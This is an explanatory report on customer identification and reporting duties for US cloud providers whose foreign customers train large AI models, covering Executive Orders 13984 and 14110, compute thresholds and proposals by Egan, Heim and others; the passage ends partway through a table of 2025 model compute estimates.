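# Customer identification and reporting duties for cloud providers when foreign customers train large AI models

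## Renting computing power and identifying the customer

Customer identification duties require cloud providers, which rent out computing power, to establish who their customers are and keep records about them. Reporting duties require providers to tell a government about certain uses, above all the training of large artificial intelligence (AI) models. These duties attract interest because training a large model takes thousands of specialised processors, and a company that does not own them can rent them, often in another country.

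In October 2023 President Biden ordered a rule requiring US cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed the rule in January 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order a year later, and BIS never finalized the rule.

### What a cloud provider sells

The relevant product is infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Under the standard definition in NIST's *Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS)*, the customer obtains processing, storage and networks and can run any software on them, including an operating system, while the provider controls the underlying hardware. The Department of Commerce's press release *Commerce Department Seeks Input in Development of Cyber Rules* (2021) treats IaaS as another name for cloud computing. This is slightly imprecise because cloud companies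 also sell finished programs and ready-made platforms for building them, and customers of those products cannot install whatever they like.

The smallest form of IaaS is the virtual machine, where the provider splits one physical computer among several customers and each works as if on a separate computer. A bare-metal server is a whole physical machine for one customer. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 13984* (2021), a presidential order on cybersecurity, expressly covers both in its legal definition of IaaS. Developers of large models reserve clusters of thousands of AI chips on a fast common network for weeks or months at a time. The definition has no upper limit on size, so a reserved cluster counts as IaaS as long as the customer runs its own software on it.

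*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Oracle and Nvidia among the US companies that rent out the most advanced computing power. By 2023, the computing power used in training had grown 55-million-fold since 2010, and most developers found it impractical to build their own data centres.

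Some customers rent from these companies through a reseller, a firm that opens an account with the provider and rents the capacity to its own customers. It may also provide consulting or technical support. A foreign reseller is one that is not a US person. NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), a draft report by a committee that advises the US president on telecommunications security, puts resellers' share of total sales at a tiny percentage and foreign resellers' share even lower.

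### Training runs and how to count them

The Department of Commerce's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), defines a training run as any process in which an AI model learns from data using computing power. A model consists largely of numbers called weights. During training, the computer repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Each adjustment consists of multiplications and additions, and their total number is the usual measure of a run's size.

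The common unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Biden's order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines it as an operation on numbers that a computer stores as an integer multiplied by a power of a fixed base, much as in scientific notation. The order has a separate definition for operations on whole numbers. FLOP, a quantity of work, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the speed of a chip. The two stand to each other as kilometres to kilometres per hour, and a simple product connects them:

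operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak reached

Suppose a hypothetical chip can perform 10^15 operations per second. Ten thousand of them running for 90 days would use 21.6 million chip-hours and, at full speed, perform about 7.8 × 10^25 operations. Real runs are slower because chips wait for data and for one another. At 40 percent of full speed, the total would be about 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

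A provider already has most of the information it needs to estimate how much computing a customer has done. As Egan and Heim point out, it bills by the chip-hour and knows which chips it has rented out, so it can calculate an upper limit on the customer's computing operations without looking at the customer's code or data. But it can only estimate what share of the chips' peak performance the customer used, and what share of the hours went into training, since customers also use the same chips to run finished models.

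### How banks know their customers

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a seller to establish and record who its customer really is. They come from laws against money laundering. In the US, for example, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, every bank that must run an anti-money-laundering programme must also have a written Customer Identification Program (CIP).

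When a foreign company applies for a bank account, the bank first collects its name, a business address and an official identification number or, if it has no such number, a government document certifying that the company exists. To verify this information, the bank may ask for articles of incorporation or a business licence, compare the details with a public database, or check references with other banks. It must form a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity, but it doesn't have to be certain. The bank's customer identification program (CIP) must also state when the bank will refuse an account, close an existing one or file a suspicious activity report if it cannot form that belief. Staff also check the name against government lists of terrorists. The bank keeps the identifying information for five years after the account closes.

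A company's name may reveal little about the people behind it, so banks also look for beneficial owners. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, guidance from the Treasury's financial crime agency, describes these as any individual who owns 25 percent or more of the company, plus an individual who controls it. Banks must also understand why the customer wants the account and watch for suspicious transactions. In February 2026 the agency stopped requiring banks to repeat the ownership check each time a customer opens a new account. The international standard, which the Caribbean task force on money laundering reproduces as CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, has the same core. A bank that suspects laundering should identify the customer and the beneficial owner, and report to the national financial intelligence unit.

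A bank keeps its customer identification files. The government learns what is in them only when a rule requires the bank to report or when investigators make a legal demand. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud providers also have separate identification and reporting parts, which are easy to confuse. A provider could have a complete file on a customer training a very large model without any official knowing about the training run.

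### Who could know of a run: an invented case

Suppose a developer in country A rents the ten thousand chips from the earlier example for 90 days. The chips belong to a US cloud company and are in a data centre in country B, the host country. The developer's engineers log in from country A, so no chip crosses a border.

The US cloud provider has the name on the contract, the source of payment, the internet addresses from which the customer's engineers connect, and the number of chip-hours used. The US government receives none of this by default. Egan and Heim noted that in 2023 US providers did not even have to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced AI chips. US officials can demand records from a company under their jurisdiction, but someone must first suspect that the records are worth demanding. A duty to report large training runs by foreign customers would give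 the government the developer's name without such a demand.

Country B's government probably knows about the data centre, because it will have dealt with the land, the grid connection and the taxes. It probably does not know who is using it, because the contract is between two foreign companies and a large data centre serves many customers at once. Steady electricity use shows that the machines are busy, but little about whose work they are doing. Country A has authority over the developer and could ask it about the project, or might hear of it from investors or the press. However, Country A has no chip imports to alert it and no data centre to inspect. Other governments depend on what these three choose to share, or on espionage.

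If the developer rents through a reseller from country C, the US provider still counts every chip-hour, but its contract is in the reseller's name, and the developer's name and payment details are in country C. NSTAC described the same problem in cyberattacks, where the hosting company, the reseller and the internet service provider each hold different information.

The points so far concern visibility, meaning whether a government knows that a run is planned or under way, who is behind it and how large it is. The power to stop the run is distributed differently. Country B could cut the electricity without ever learning whose model it had interrupted. The US company can close the account on any of the 90 days. This is the biggest difference between renting and selling, because an exported chip cannot be recalled, whereas Egan and Heim stress that a provider can restrict or end cloud access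 at any point. The US government might know everything about the run and still have no legal ground to halt it, since a reporting rule alone does not provide one.

Egan and Heim treat visibility as a precondition for any effective action, whether a general ban or something narrower. Other proposals combine visibility with action. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using know-your-customer (KYC) checks to control access. Providers would have to refuse computing power above a threshold to anyone whose identity they had not verified, and regulators could link the scheme to licences or to a pause in development. This is much more demanding than record-keeping because someone has to decide who may train models.

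### Executive Order 13984

Know-your-customer policy for cloud providers in the United States began with Executive Order 13984, which was a response to hacking and does not mention AI. Trump signed it on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term.

The order targeted attackers abroad who rent servers from US companies with a stolen credit card or a false identity, or sometimes on a free trial. They use the servers to pass commands to malicious software on victims' computers, or to store what the software steals. NSTAC reported that attackers could set up such a server within minutes or hours, dismantle it as quickly, and start again with another provider. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services*, renting in the United States also makes the traffic appear domestic, which helps the attacker evade government surveillance. By the time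 investigators have served legal papers on the provider, the account is empty. If a foreign reseller supplied the account, there may be no customer name on file.

On the day Trump signed the order, his national security adviser, O'Brien (2021), said that abuse of US cloud services had played a role in "every cyber incident during the last four years", including the intrusions at the security firm FireEye and the software maker SolarWinds. He offered no evidence for this claim. Two years later, NSTAC found that nobody had properly documented how common the abuse was.

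Trump gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose two sets of regulations. The first would require US providers to verify the identity of every foreign person opening or keeping an account. According to the Federal Register text, providers would record the person's name, address, national identification number, means of payment, email address and telephone number, as well as the IP addresses used to reach the account and the date and time of each access. The Secretary could exempt providers that followed good security practice. Under the second set, if a foreign person, or a significant number of people in a foreign country, used or resold US services for hacking, the Secretary could forbid providers to serve them or set conditions on that service.

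This design fits AI training poorly in that the required records leave out how much computing a customer used, since a hacker may need only one cheap server for an afternoon. Providers also did not have to send the records to anyone. The definitions, however, are broad. A US IaaS product is any that a US person owns, wherever it is located, or that anyone operates on US territory. The developer in country A is a foreign person and a US company owns the chips in country B, so on its face the order would cover their contract.

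### The 2021 advance notice

Biden quickly reversed many of Trump's last orders but kept this one after several large cyberattacks, as Nextgov's *Commerce Seeks Comment to Implement Trump Cybersecurity Order on Logging Foreign Actors* (2021) reported. The Commerce Department missed the 180-day deadline. On 24 September it published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), an advance notice, which US agencies use to seek views before drafting a rule. The department asked fifteen questions and allowed a month for replies. It asked, among other things, whether providers could check only foreign customers or would in practice have to check everyone, and whether they knew who really used the capacity that resellers bought. It also asked whether, since attackers can obtain false documents, it would be better to watch accounts over time than to concentrate on the day they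 open.

The Department of Commerce received twenty-one comments. It noted in its later summary that providers collected no uniform set of data from new customers, though they normally required an email address and a means of payment. Commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers, but some doubted that it would stop capable attackers, and most expected substantial costs. Those who addressed the definition of a US person wanted it to exclude foreign subsidiaries, which is the most important point in the comments for AI training. If the US company in the invented case holds its data centre through a subsidiary registered in country B, and that subsidiary is the developer's provider, the exclusion could take the contract outside the rule.

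In one of the more hostile comments, the Washington think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2021) argued that a provider can tell foreigners from Americans only by making Americans prove that they are American, since otherwise a foreigner could just claim to be one. Staff would have to examine documents remotely, in many languages, and the stored copies would attract hackers. ITIF also argued that the customers the government most wanted to find would use stolen payment details, hide behind shell companies or buy accounts that had already passed the check. In 2023, NSTAC similarly judged that identity checks on foreign customers were unlikely to reduce the abuse and would give attackers another reason to pose as Americans. Neither side had much data, and one government official told the committee that there were none on whether the requirement would be useful.

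These objections are somewhat weaker when the customer wants ten thousand chips for three months, because a stolen credit card will not pay for that. Egan and Heim expected a scheme limited to the largest training runs to affect only a handful of customers. Their contracts would often state the amount of computing in advance, and they would already have given their ownership papers to a bank. Shell companies and resellers remain a problem, since a well-funded developer can use them at least as easily as a hacker can.

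The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took over the Commerce Department's programme for securing information technology supply chains in 2022, and Executive Order 13984 is now among that programme's authorities, according to the bureau's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). Commerce had still not proposed a rule when Biden issued his order on AI in October 2023. He based its cloud provisions on the same national emergency over hacking, used the 2021 definitions of a foreign person and of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), and added a duty to report training runs. Trump's revocation of the AI order removed that duty but left Executive Order 13984 in force, and a March 2026 presidential notice in the Federal Register still lists that order among the measures taken under the emergency.

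## The argument for observing training runs through cloud providers

Egan and Heim published their proposal in October 2023, the month Biden signed his order on AI. A year earlier, the United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, partly to keep them from the Chinese military. The restrictions covered only the chips themselves, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from a cloud provider. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had warned of this in May 2023.

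Egan and Heim saw this as a gap but opposed closing it with a ban. They wanted the government first to find out who was renting large amounts of computing power. They also worried about models from American companies, since a very capable model, whoever trained it, might help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. Their scheme would therefore apply to domestic as well as foreign customers.

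### Egan and Heim's proposal

The threshold would initially be the amount of computing used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models of 2023. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so Egan and Heim expected any customer above the threshold to be able to afford the paperwork. The government would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it as better algorithms achieved the same results with less computing, or raise it as society became better at coping with powerful models.

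Providers would track each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing an identity check would lose access. The check would require proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of directors and board members, along with every beneficial owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and official identification number. The provider would also ask what the computing was for and, if the customer was renting the chips out to others, who was using them. In the hypothetical case, the US provider would have to ask the reseller in country C about the developer in country A.

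The provider would keep most of this information and report only customers that matched a high-risk profile defined by the government. Warning signs might include strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, an order for much more computing than the leading models of the day required, or a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence for certain US technology. A Norwegian company training a model the size of GPT-4 would probably show none of these signs, so the provider would have no duty to tell the government about the run. Biden's order went further, requiring a report whenever a foreign customer's run exceeded the order's threshold.

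Egan and Heim wanted a new unit in the Commerce Department to run the scheme, with powers to penalise providers and order them to suspend a customer. They suggested building on Executive Order 13984, with light checks for all customers and thorough ones for the largest. Microsoft had already called for such know-your-customer rules. Egan and Heim welcomed its support but warned that officials who knew less than the companies might end up serving the companies' interests.

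### Reporting or a ban

In July 2023 a member of Congress introduced a bill to prohibit support for the remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. Egan and Heim thought such a ban would be hard to enforce and that US cloud and chip companies would lose market share. They expected that China would put all its effort into producing its own chips or rent elsewhere, and that the US government would learn less about what Chinese developers were doing.

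Heim and Egan (2023) developed the comparison with chip exports in a comment to BIS that December, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. They argued that a government can control which country a chip first goes to, but has little control over who owns it later and none over how it is used. Small shipments can also add up to a large cluster inside China. A cloud provider, by contrast, can check the customer's identity and usage for as long as the contract lasts. Heim and Egan proposed barring organisations on the Entity List from renting above the threshold, while letting other Chinese companies keep renting under observation.

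They argued that the United States could safely wait before restricting anyone else. American developers would probably build the next generation of models first, and Biden's order required them to give the government their safety test results. Officials would therefore learn of new dangers early and could then quickly cut off foreign customers. This argument is weaker now that Trump has revoked the order. It also depends on the report arriving early, because closing an account stops further training but does not retrieve a finished model the customer has already copied.

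CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* also advised BIS against controls on US companies' cloud services to Chinese customers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was most concerned about Chinese providers' own data centres outside China, and the October 2023 chip rules already covered those.

In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) explains that supporters of restricting Chinese access to US cloud computing find it inconsistent to refuse to sell China chips but rent it the same chips' computing power, which helps Chinese developers catch up with American ones. Tan expects that Washington will eventually have to restrict cloud access if it continues its present policy, and BIS began licensing that access in November 2026. Tan also gives two reasons for delay. First, surveillance law allows US agencies to collect information from US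 cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so Chinese customers may be a source of intelligence, although nobody outside government knows how good a source. Second, the threat of cutting them off is useful in negotiations only until Washington carries it out.

Restrictions would still require customer identification, since a provider cannot refuse a forbidden customer without recognising it. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a 2026 article in Issues in Science and Technology by a CNAS visiting fellow, makes this point in support of a bill to extend export controls to remote access. It gives the example of Shenzhen University, whose use of restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon Web Services came to light only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. The article also answers the objection that such rules amount to surveillance, arguing that providers would report customers'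 identities but not the contents of their files.

### The provider's roles in *Governing Through the Cloud*

In March 2024, Egan and Heim returned to the subject with six other researchers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, describe four roles for a provider:

- Securing: protecting its data centres, and the models in them, against theft and attack.
- Record keeping: storing information about customers and the computing they use.
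- Verifying: actively checking who the customers are and whether what they say about their work is true.
- Enforcing: limiting or ending access for a customer that breaks the rules.

Verification is the main addition to the 2023 proposal. Biden's order required American developers to report their own large training runs, but gave the government no way to check their claims. Suppose a developer says it used a cluster to train several small models, none large enough to report. The provider could compare this claim with its own usage data and refer the case to the regulator if the two did not match. The provider could also refuse to supply the cluster until the developer proved it had notified the government.

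Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as separate from all four roles. They judge record keeping and closing accounts highly feasible with existing tools. They think providers can likely check the type of work for the largest jobs, but cannot check which data went into a model without looking at the customer's confidential files.

Heim and colleagues also found that, apart from the existing power to cut off foreign hackers, nobody had explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later. When the provider and the developer are the same company, as at Google, or close partners, as Microsoft and OpenAI were, both profit from fast progress and have a reason to collude in false reports. Heim and colleagues suggested outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for providers. They offered all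 this as a model for discussion and left the legal problems of applying it abroad to later research.

Some of the same researchers have since written or spoken about the chips themselves. Fist co-wrote CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. Egan, now at CNAS, said in TaiwanPlus' *Selling H200s to China Erodes Main U.S. Advantage* (2026) that preventing military use of advanced chips was "virtually impossible".

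### What the advocates expected to miss

A threshold based on computing power leaves out small specialised models. Egan and Heim acknowledged that some models that needed little computing already raised concerns about biochemical weapons or hacking. Lowering the threshold far enough to include them would have produced more reports than officials could use. Their proposal also focused on training and did not settle how to oversee the running of finished models, which can also take a great deal of computing.

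Billing records can also make a run look larger than it is. Egan and Heim estimated that a developer may use two to four times as much computing on the whole project as on the final run, because it tries out many versions first. A provider that counted only chip-hours would therefore flag some customers whose models were below the threshold.

In their comment to BIS, Heim and Egan described how a Chinese company could rent foreign chips for many small jobs, none of which would reach the threshold, and so free its own chips at home for a large training run. They proposed that the Commerce Department collect figures every six months on how much computing US providers were supplying to each region. A sudden increase could reveal this pattern, but would not show which company was training a model.

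### Six premises

Neither paper sets out its argument as a list of premises. For training outside the United States, the argument depends on the following six.

1. **Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that it stands out.** Heim and Egan calculated that a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, would occupy 48,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days and cost at least $350 million. The premise would fail if developers could reach the frontier with far less, and Heim and colleagues conceded that new hardware and software might make this possible. Tan gives an example of a smaller rental that may still matter. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 advanced chips through an Indonesian data centre, which is enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one.

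2. **Enough of the offshore training takes place in US-controlled clouds.** If the main foreign developers own their data centres or rent from non-American companies, a duty on US providers will reveal little. Egan and Heim relied on the fact that US companies owned most of the world's large data centres, but only a minority of these contained AI chips and nobody knew the exact number. Tan's examples point the other way, among them a $1.2 billion deal between the Chinese company Tencent and a Japanese cloud provider. How much is enough depends on the purpose. Half of all runs might be sufficient to follow general trends, but a government looking for one dangerous project could easily miss it.

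3. **US law reaches those clouds.** This could fail if the operator is a foreign subsidiary outside the rule, or if the host country forbids it to hand over customer data. Heim and colleagues expected trouble with European privacy law in particular. Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access* disputes the premise on other grounds. It argues that the export control statute covers only transfers of goods, software and technology, and that BIS itself said in 2009 that remote access was not an export. This is an objection to licensing under export law. Biden's reporting duty rested on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. Heim and colleagues noted that critics might see a permanent emergency as an abuse of power.

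4. **The provider can recognise a large run and identify the developer.** Tan doubts this because a developer can divide the work among several clusters, hide behind shell companies and disguise its internet addresses. Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) raises the same problem of shell companies with chip buyers in China. Heim and colleagues replied that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would have to divide the next one among more than ten providers to stay below it, and few companies have the capacity. But this holds only for a run ten times the threshold. For a run 50 percent above it, two providers would be enough.

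5. **The duty does not drive the customers away.** Customers who value secrecy might move to providers in countries without such a rule. Heim and Egan expected data protection laws and the need for nearby data centres to slow this down at first. They conceded, however, that US companies might transfer their overseas data centres to foreign owners to escape the rule. Tan reports a related fear that the cost of checking customers will lead foreign data centres to replace US chips with Chinese ones, although China currently has few to export. A duty to report costs customers less than a ban, so fewer should leave, but those with something to hide have the strongest reason to go.

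6. **Someone acts on the reports.** Officials need the staff to read them and the legal power to respond. Tan cites findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US agencies for Congress, that BIS was already stretched thin checking exports of hardware. Providers, too, may ignore a duty that nobody enforces. Egan and Heim pointed to the Bank Secrecy Act, under which US banks had to report large cash transactions. Regulators did not enforce this from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, and so did customers' efforts to avoid it.

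## The 2023 order and the training runs it covered

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 provisionally defined the training runs that cloud providers would have to look for. Subsections (c) to (e) concern cloud providers and their foreign customers. Subsections (a) and (b) concern companies that develop models or own computing clusters, and they rest on a different statute.

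### What cloud providers would have had to do

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations on reports of training runs within 90 days and on identity checks by resellers within 180 days. Cloud providers would have had no duties under the order until those regulations became final, which never happened.

Under subsection (c)(i), a US provider would have to report to the Commerce Department when a foreign person used its services to train a large AI model that might help someone carry out cyberattacks. The report had to identify the customer and disclose that the training run existed. The Secretary could ask for more, but the order did not require the model's size, its purpose or the location of the chips, and it set no deadline. The word "when" suggests a report at the start of the contract. Egan and Heim's argument for quick intervention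 depends on that timing, but the text would allow regulations to set a later date.

Subsection (c)(ii) would require a US provider to bar foreign resellers from offering its services unless they reported each time a foreign customer used those services for a covered training run. The provider would then forward the reports to the Commerce Department. In the invented case, the reseller in country C would have to name the developer in country A or lose access to the provider's chips. Biden made the American provider responsible for enforcing the duty because the US government has little power over a company in country C.

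Subsection (d) was much broader, because it covered every foreign customer of a foreign reseller, including someone renting one small server. The US provider would have to ensure that its resellers verified these customers' identities and kept nearly the same records as the 2021 order required of providers. The required records again left out the amount of computing used. Resellers would also have to protect the records from outsiders. The Secretary could exempt a particular reseller or type of account, for example if it followed good security practice.

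Subsection (e) gave the Secretary the president's powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Biden relied on the emergency over hacking that President Obama had declared in April 2015, which is why the cloud provisions cover only foreign customers and define the models of concern by how useful they could be to hackers. Elsewhere in the order, Biden also raised concerns about biological weapons and loss of human control.

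### Developers and owners of clusters

For subsections (a) and (b), Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry's contribution to national defence. He gave the Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports and set interim thresholds.

| | Developers, 4.2(a)(i) | Cluster owners, 4.2(a)(ii) | Cloud providers, 4.2(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Defense Production Act | Defense Production Act | IEEPA |
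| Subject of the report | The company's own models | The company's own cluster | A foreign customer's training run |
| Minimum contents | Current and planned training, security measures, who holds the weights, safety test results | Existence, location and total computing power | Customer's identity and existence of the run |
| Interim test | More than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | A cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^26 operations *and* a cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second |

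Officials would have learned far more from a developer's report than from a cloud provider's. The developer had to describe, among other things, the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. The cloud provider's report contained only the customer's name and the fact of a training run, but it did not depend on the developer's cooperation. Although the order refers to "companies" without exempting foreign ones, a foreign developer could ignore a letter from the Commerce Department more easily than its American cloud provider could.

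The lower threshold for biology also applied only to developers. A foreign company could therefore have used 10^24 operations, ten times the biological threshold, to train a model on genetic sequences using rented American chips, and its provider would not have had to report the run.

### The interim test

The Secretary was to decide which models could be useful for malicious cyber activity. Until then, a model counted if it met all of these conditions:

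- It required more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- The developer trained it on machines located together in a single data centre.
- A network faster than 100 gigabits per second connected those machines, directly or through one another.
- The cluster had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The conditions are cumulative, since the sentence joins them with "and". This matters because the last one is surprisingly demanding.

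Take a chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second. This is close to the 9.89 × 10^14 used in Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, from a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models. At 40 percent of its peak, the chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so the threshold amounts to:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

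A cluster of 30,000 chips would need about 96 days, a reasonable length for a large run. But its theoretical maximum is 30,000 × 10^15 = 3 × 10^19 operations per second, less than a third of the required capacity. The run would meet the first condition but not the last, so the provider would not have to report it. The same is true of Heim and Egan's example of a run at the threshold, which uses 48,000 H100 chips for 60 days, because those chips have a combined peak of about 4.7 × 10^19 operations per second.

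To meet the capacity condition, the customer would need 100,000 of these chips, which would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. A customer willing to train for longer could use a smaller cluster and avoid a report. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats a year as the practical limit for a training run. In a year, a cluster just below the capacity condition, running at 40 percent of its peak, could perform almost 1.3 × 10^27 operations, nearly thirteen times the threshold.

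Two readings of the order would narrow this gap. Chips typically work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and Biden did not specify which to count. Counting the faster speed would bring the 30,000 chips to 6 × 10^19, which is still too low. He also did not say whether "cluster" meant the machines the customer had reserved or everything on the same network. Counting the whole network would be an odd way to identify dangerous models, because it would cover a customer with 30,000 chips in a very large data centre but not one with the same chips in a smaller data centre.

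The drafters probably did not intend this. Subsection (b) describes the cluster in almost the same words, and there it makes sense as a separate reason for an owner to report. The drafters may have copied the description into subsection (c), where it became an extra condition for a model to be covered. The Secretary could have removed it, and the 2024 proposed rule contained its own definition of a covered model.

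The growth of data centres has made the capacity test less important for the largest developers. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, about fifteen times what the test required. The developer in the invented case would still be well below that requirement, since its ten thousand chips have a peak of 10^19 operations per second. Its training run of 3.1 × 10^25 operations would not have reached the first threshold either.

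### Hard cases

**Training at several sites.** Epoch AI notes that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters, and that OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Suppose a foreign developer splits a run of 3 × 10^26 operations between two data centres, each with a capacity of 8 × 10^19 operations per second. Together they could finish in about 54 days, but neither meets the capacity condition. If both belonged to the same provider, deleting the words "single datacenter" would bring them within the condition. If they belonged to two providers, each provider would see only half the operations. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers distributed training one of the main ways to train a dangerous model on small, unmonitored clusters, and suggests that governments could respond by limiting the memory of clusters they do not monitor.

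**Fine-tuning an open model.** A developer can download a finished model's weights and train it further on its own data. This typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If the original model used 2 × 10^26 operations and the customer adds 10^24, the result "requires" more than 10^26 only if the original training is counted along with the customer's own run. The reason to count it is that the customer could not have made the new model without the original. The interim test does not settle which count applies, but the capacity condition would usually settle the case. A thousand chips could do the fine-tuning in 29 days, and their peak is a hundredth of the required capacity.

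California's 2025 law on frontier models has the same threshold of 10^26 operations but resolves the ambiguity over what counts toward it. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. This rule suits developers, who know what they have done to a model, better than it would suit a cloud provider, which sees only the work done on its own machines.

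In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which to the provider resembles ordinary use of a finished model. This computing should arguably count, since the training requires it. A developer could also do the initial training with one provider and the reinforcement learning with another. If the first stage took 6 × 10^25 operations and the second took 5 × 10^25, the total would exceed the threshold, but neither provider would see a run above it.

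**Distillation.** Here a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process, can be enough to distil the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token, where the parameters are mostly the model's weights. For an existing model with 32 billion parameters, that gives:

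6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 operations

One chip could do this in about three weeks. A version of R1 distilled into a model of this size solved 72.6 percent of the problems on the AIME mathematics test, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. Most of the computing behind the distilled model's result went into the two original models, so a provider watching for large runs would have no reason to notice the distillation.

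Epoch AI adds that these gains shrink in smaller models and may not extend beyond the tests. It guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation reduces the computing a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. That could still bring a run of 3 × 10^26 operations below the threshold.

### How many models pass 10^26

When Biden signed the order, no known model had been trained with enough compute to pass its threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) names xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first to pass it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Of these, only Grok 3 and, on a speculative estimate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations.

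There are probably more by now. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 24 by the end of 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 12 to 38. These forecasts are hard to check because developers often do not disclose how much computing they used. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. If that growth had continued from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest runs would now be well over 10^27.

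Seven of the 33 models on Epoch AI's 2025 list were foreign, from China, France or Saudi Arabia, and all seven were well below the order's threshold. The largest of the seven, the Chinese model GLM-4-Plus, was trained with an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 operations, roughly a third of the threshold.

Figures for 2026 are similar. DeepSeek reports that its V4-Pro model uses 49 billion parameters for each token and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, this took about 9.4 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold, not counting any later training. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model developed under a South Korean government project and planned for about 70 days of training on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. Even if every chip ran at full speed, assumed here to be 2.2 × 10^15 operations per second, the total would be less than 7 × 10^24 operations.

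Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is harder to classify, but it is unlikely to have passed the threshold. It has 104 billion active parameters, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, so it would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, five times as many as DeepSeek used.

None of these public estimates puts a foreign model above 10^26 operations. If they are right and there were no larger secret runs, the cloud reporting duty would have produced no reports on these foreign developers, even if every provider had complied and the duty had no capacity condition. So far, only the largest American runs have crossed the threshold.

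### Training compute as a marker of capability

This would not matter much if models below the threshold were too weak to be a concern. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and lists it beside its estimates of training compute. These models all came out in 2025:

| Model | Country | Release | Operations | Estimate accurate within | ECI |
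|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | US | July | 5.0 × 10^26 | 30× | 147 |
| Grok 3 | US | February | 3.5 × 10^26 | 10× | 139 |
| GPT-5 | US | August | 6.6 × 10^25 | 30× | 150 |
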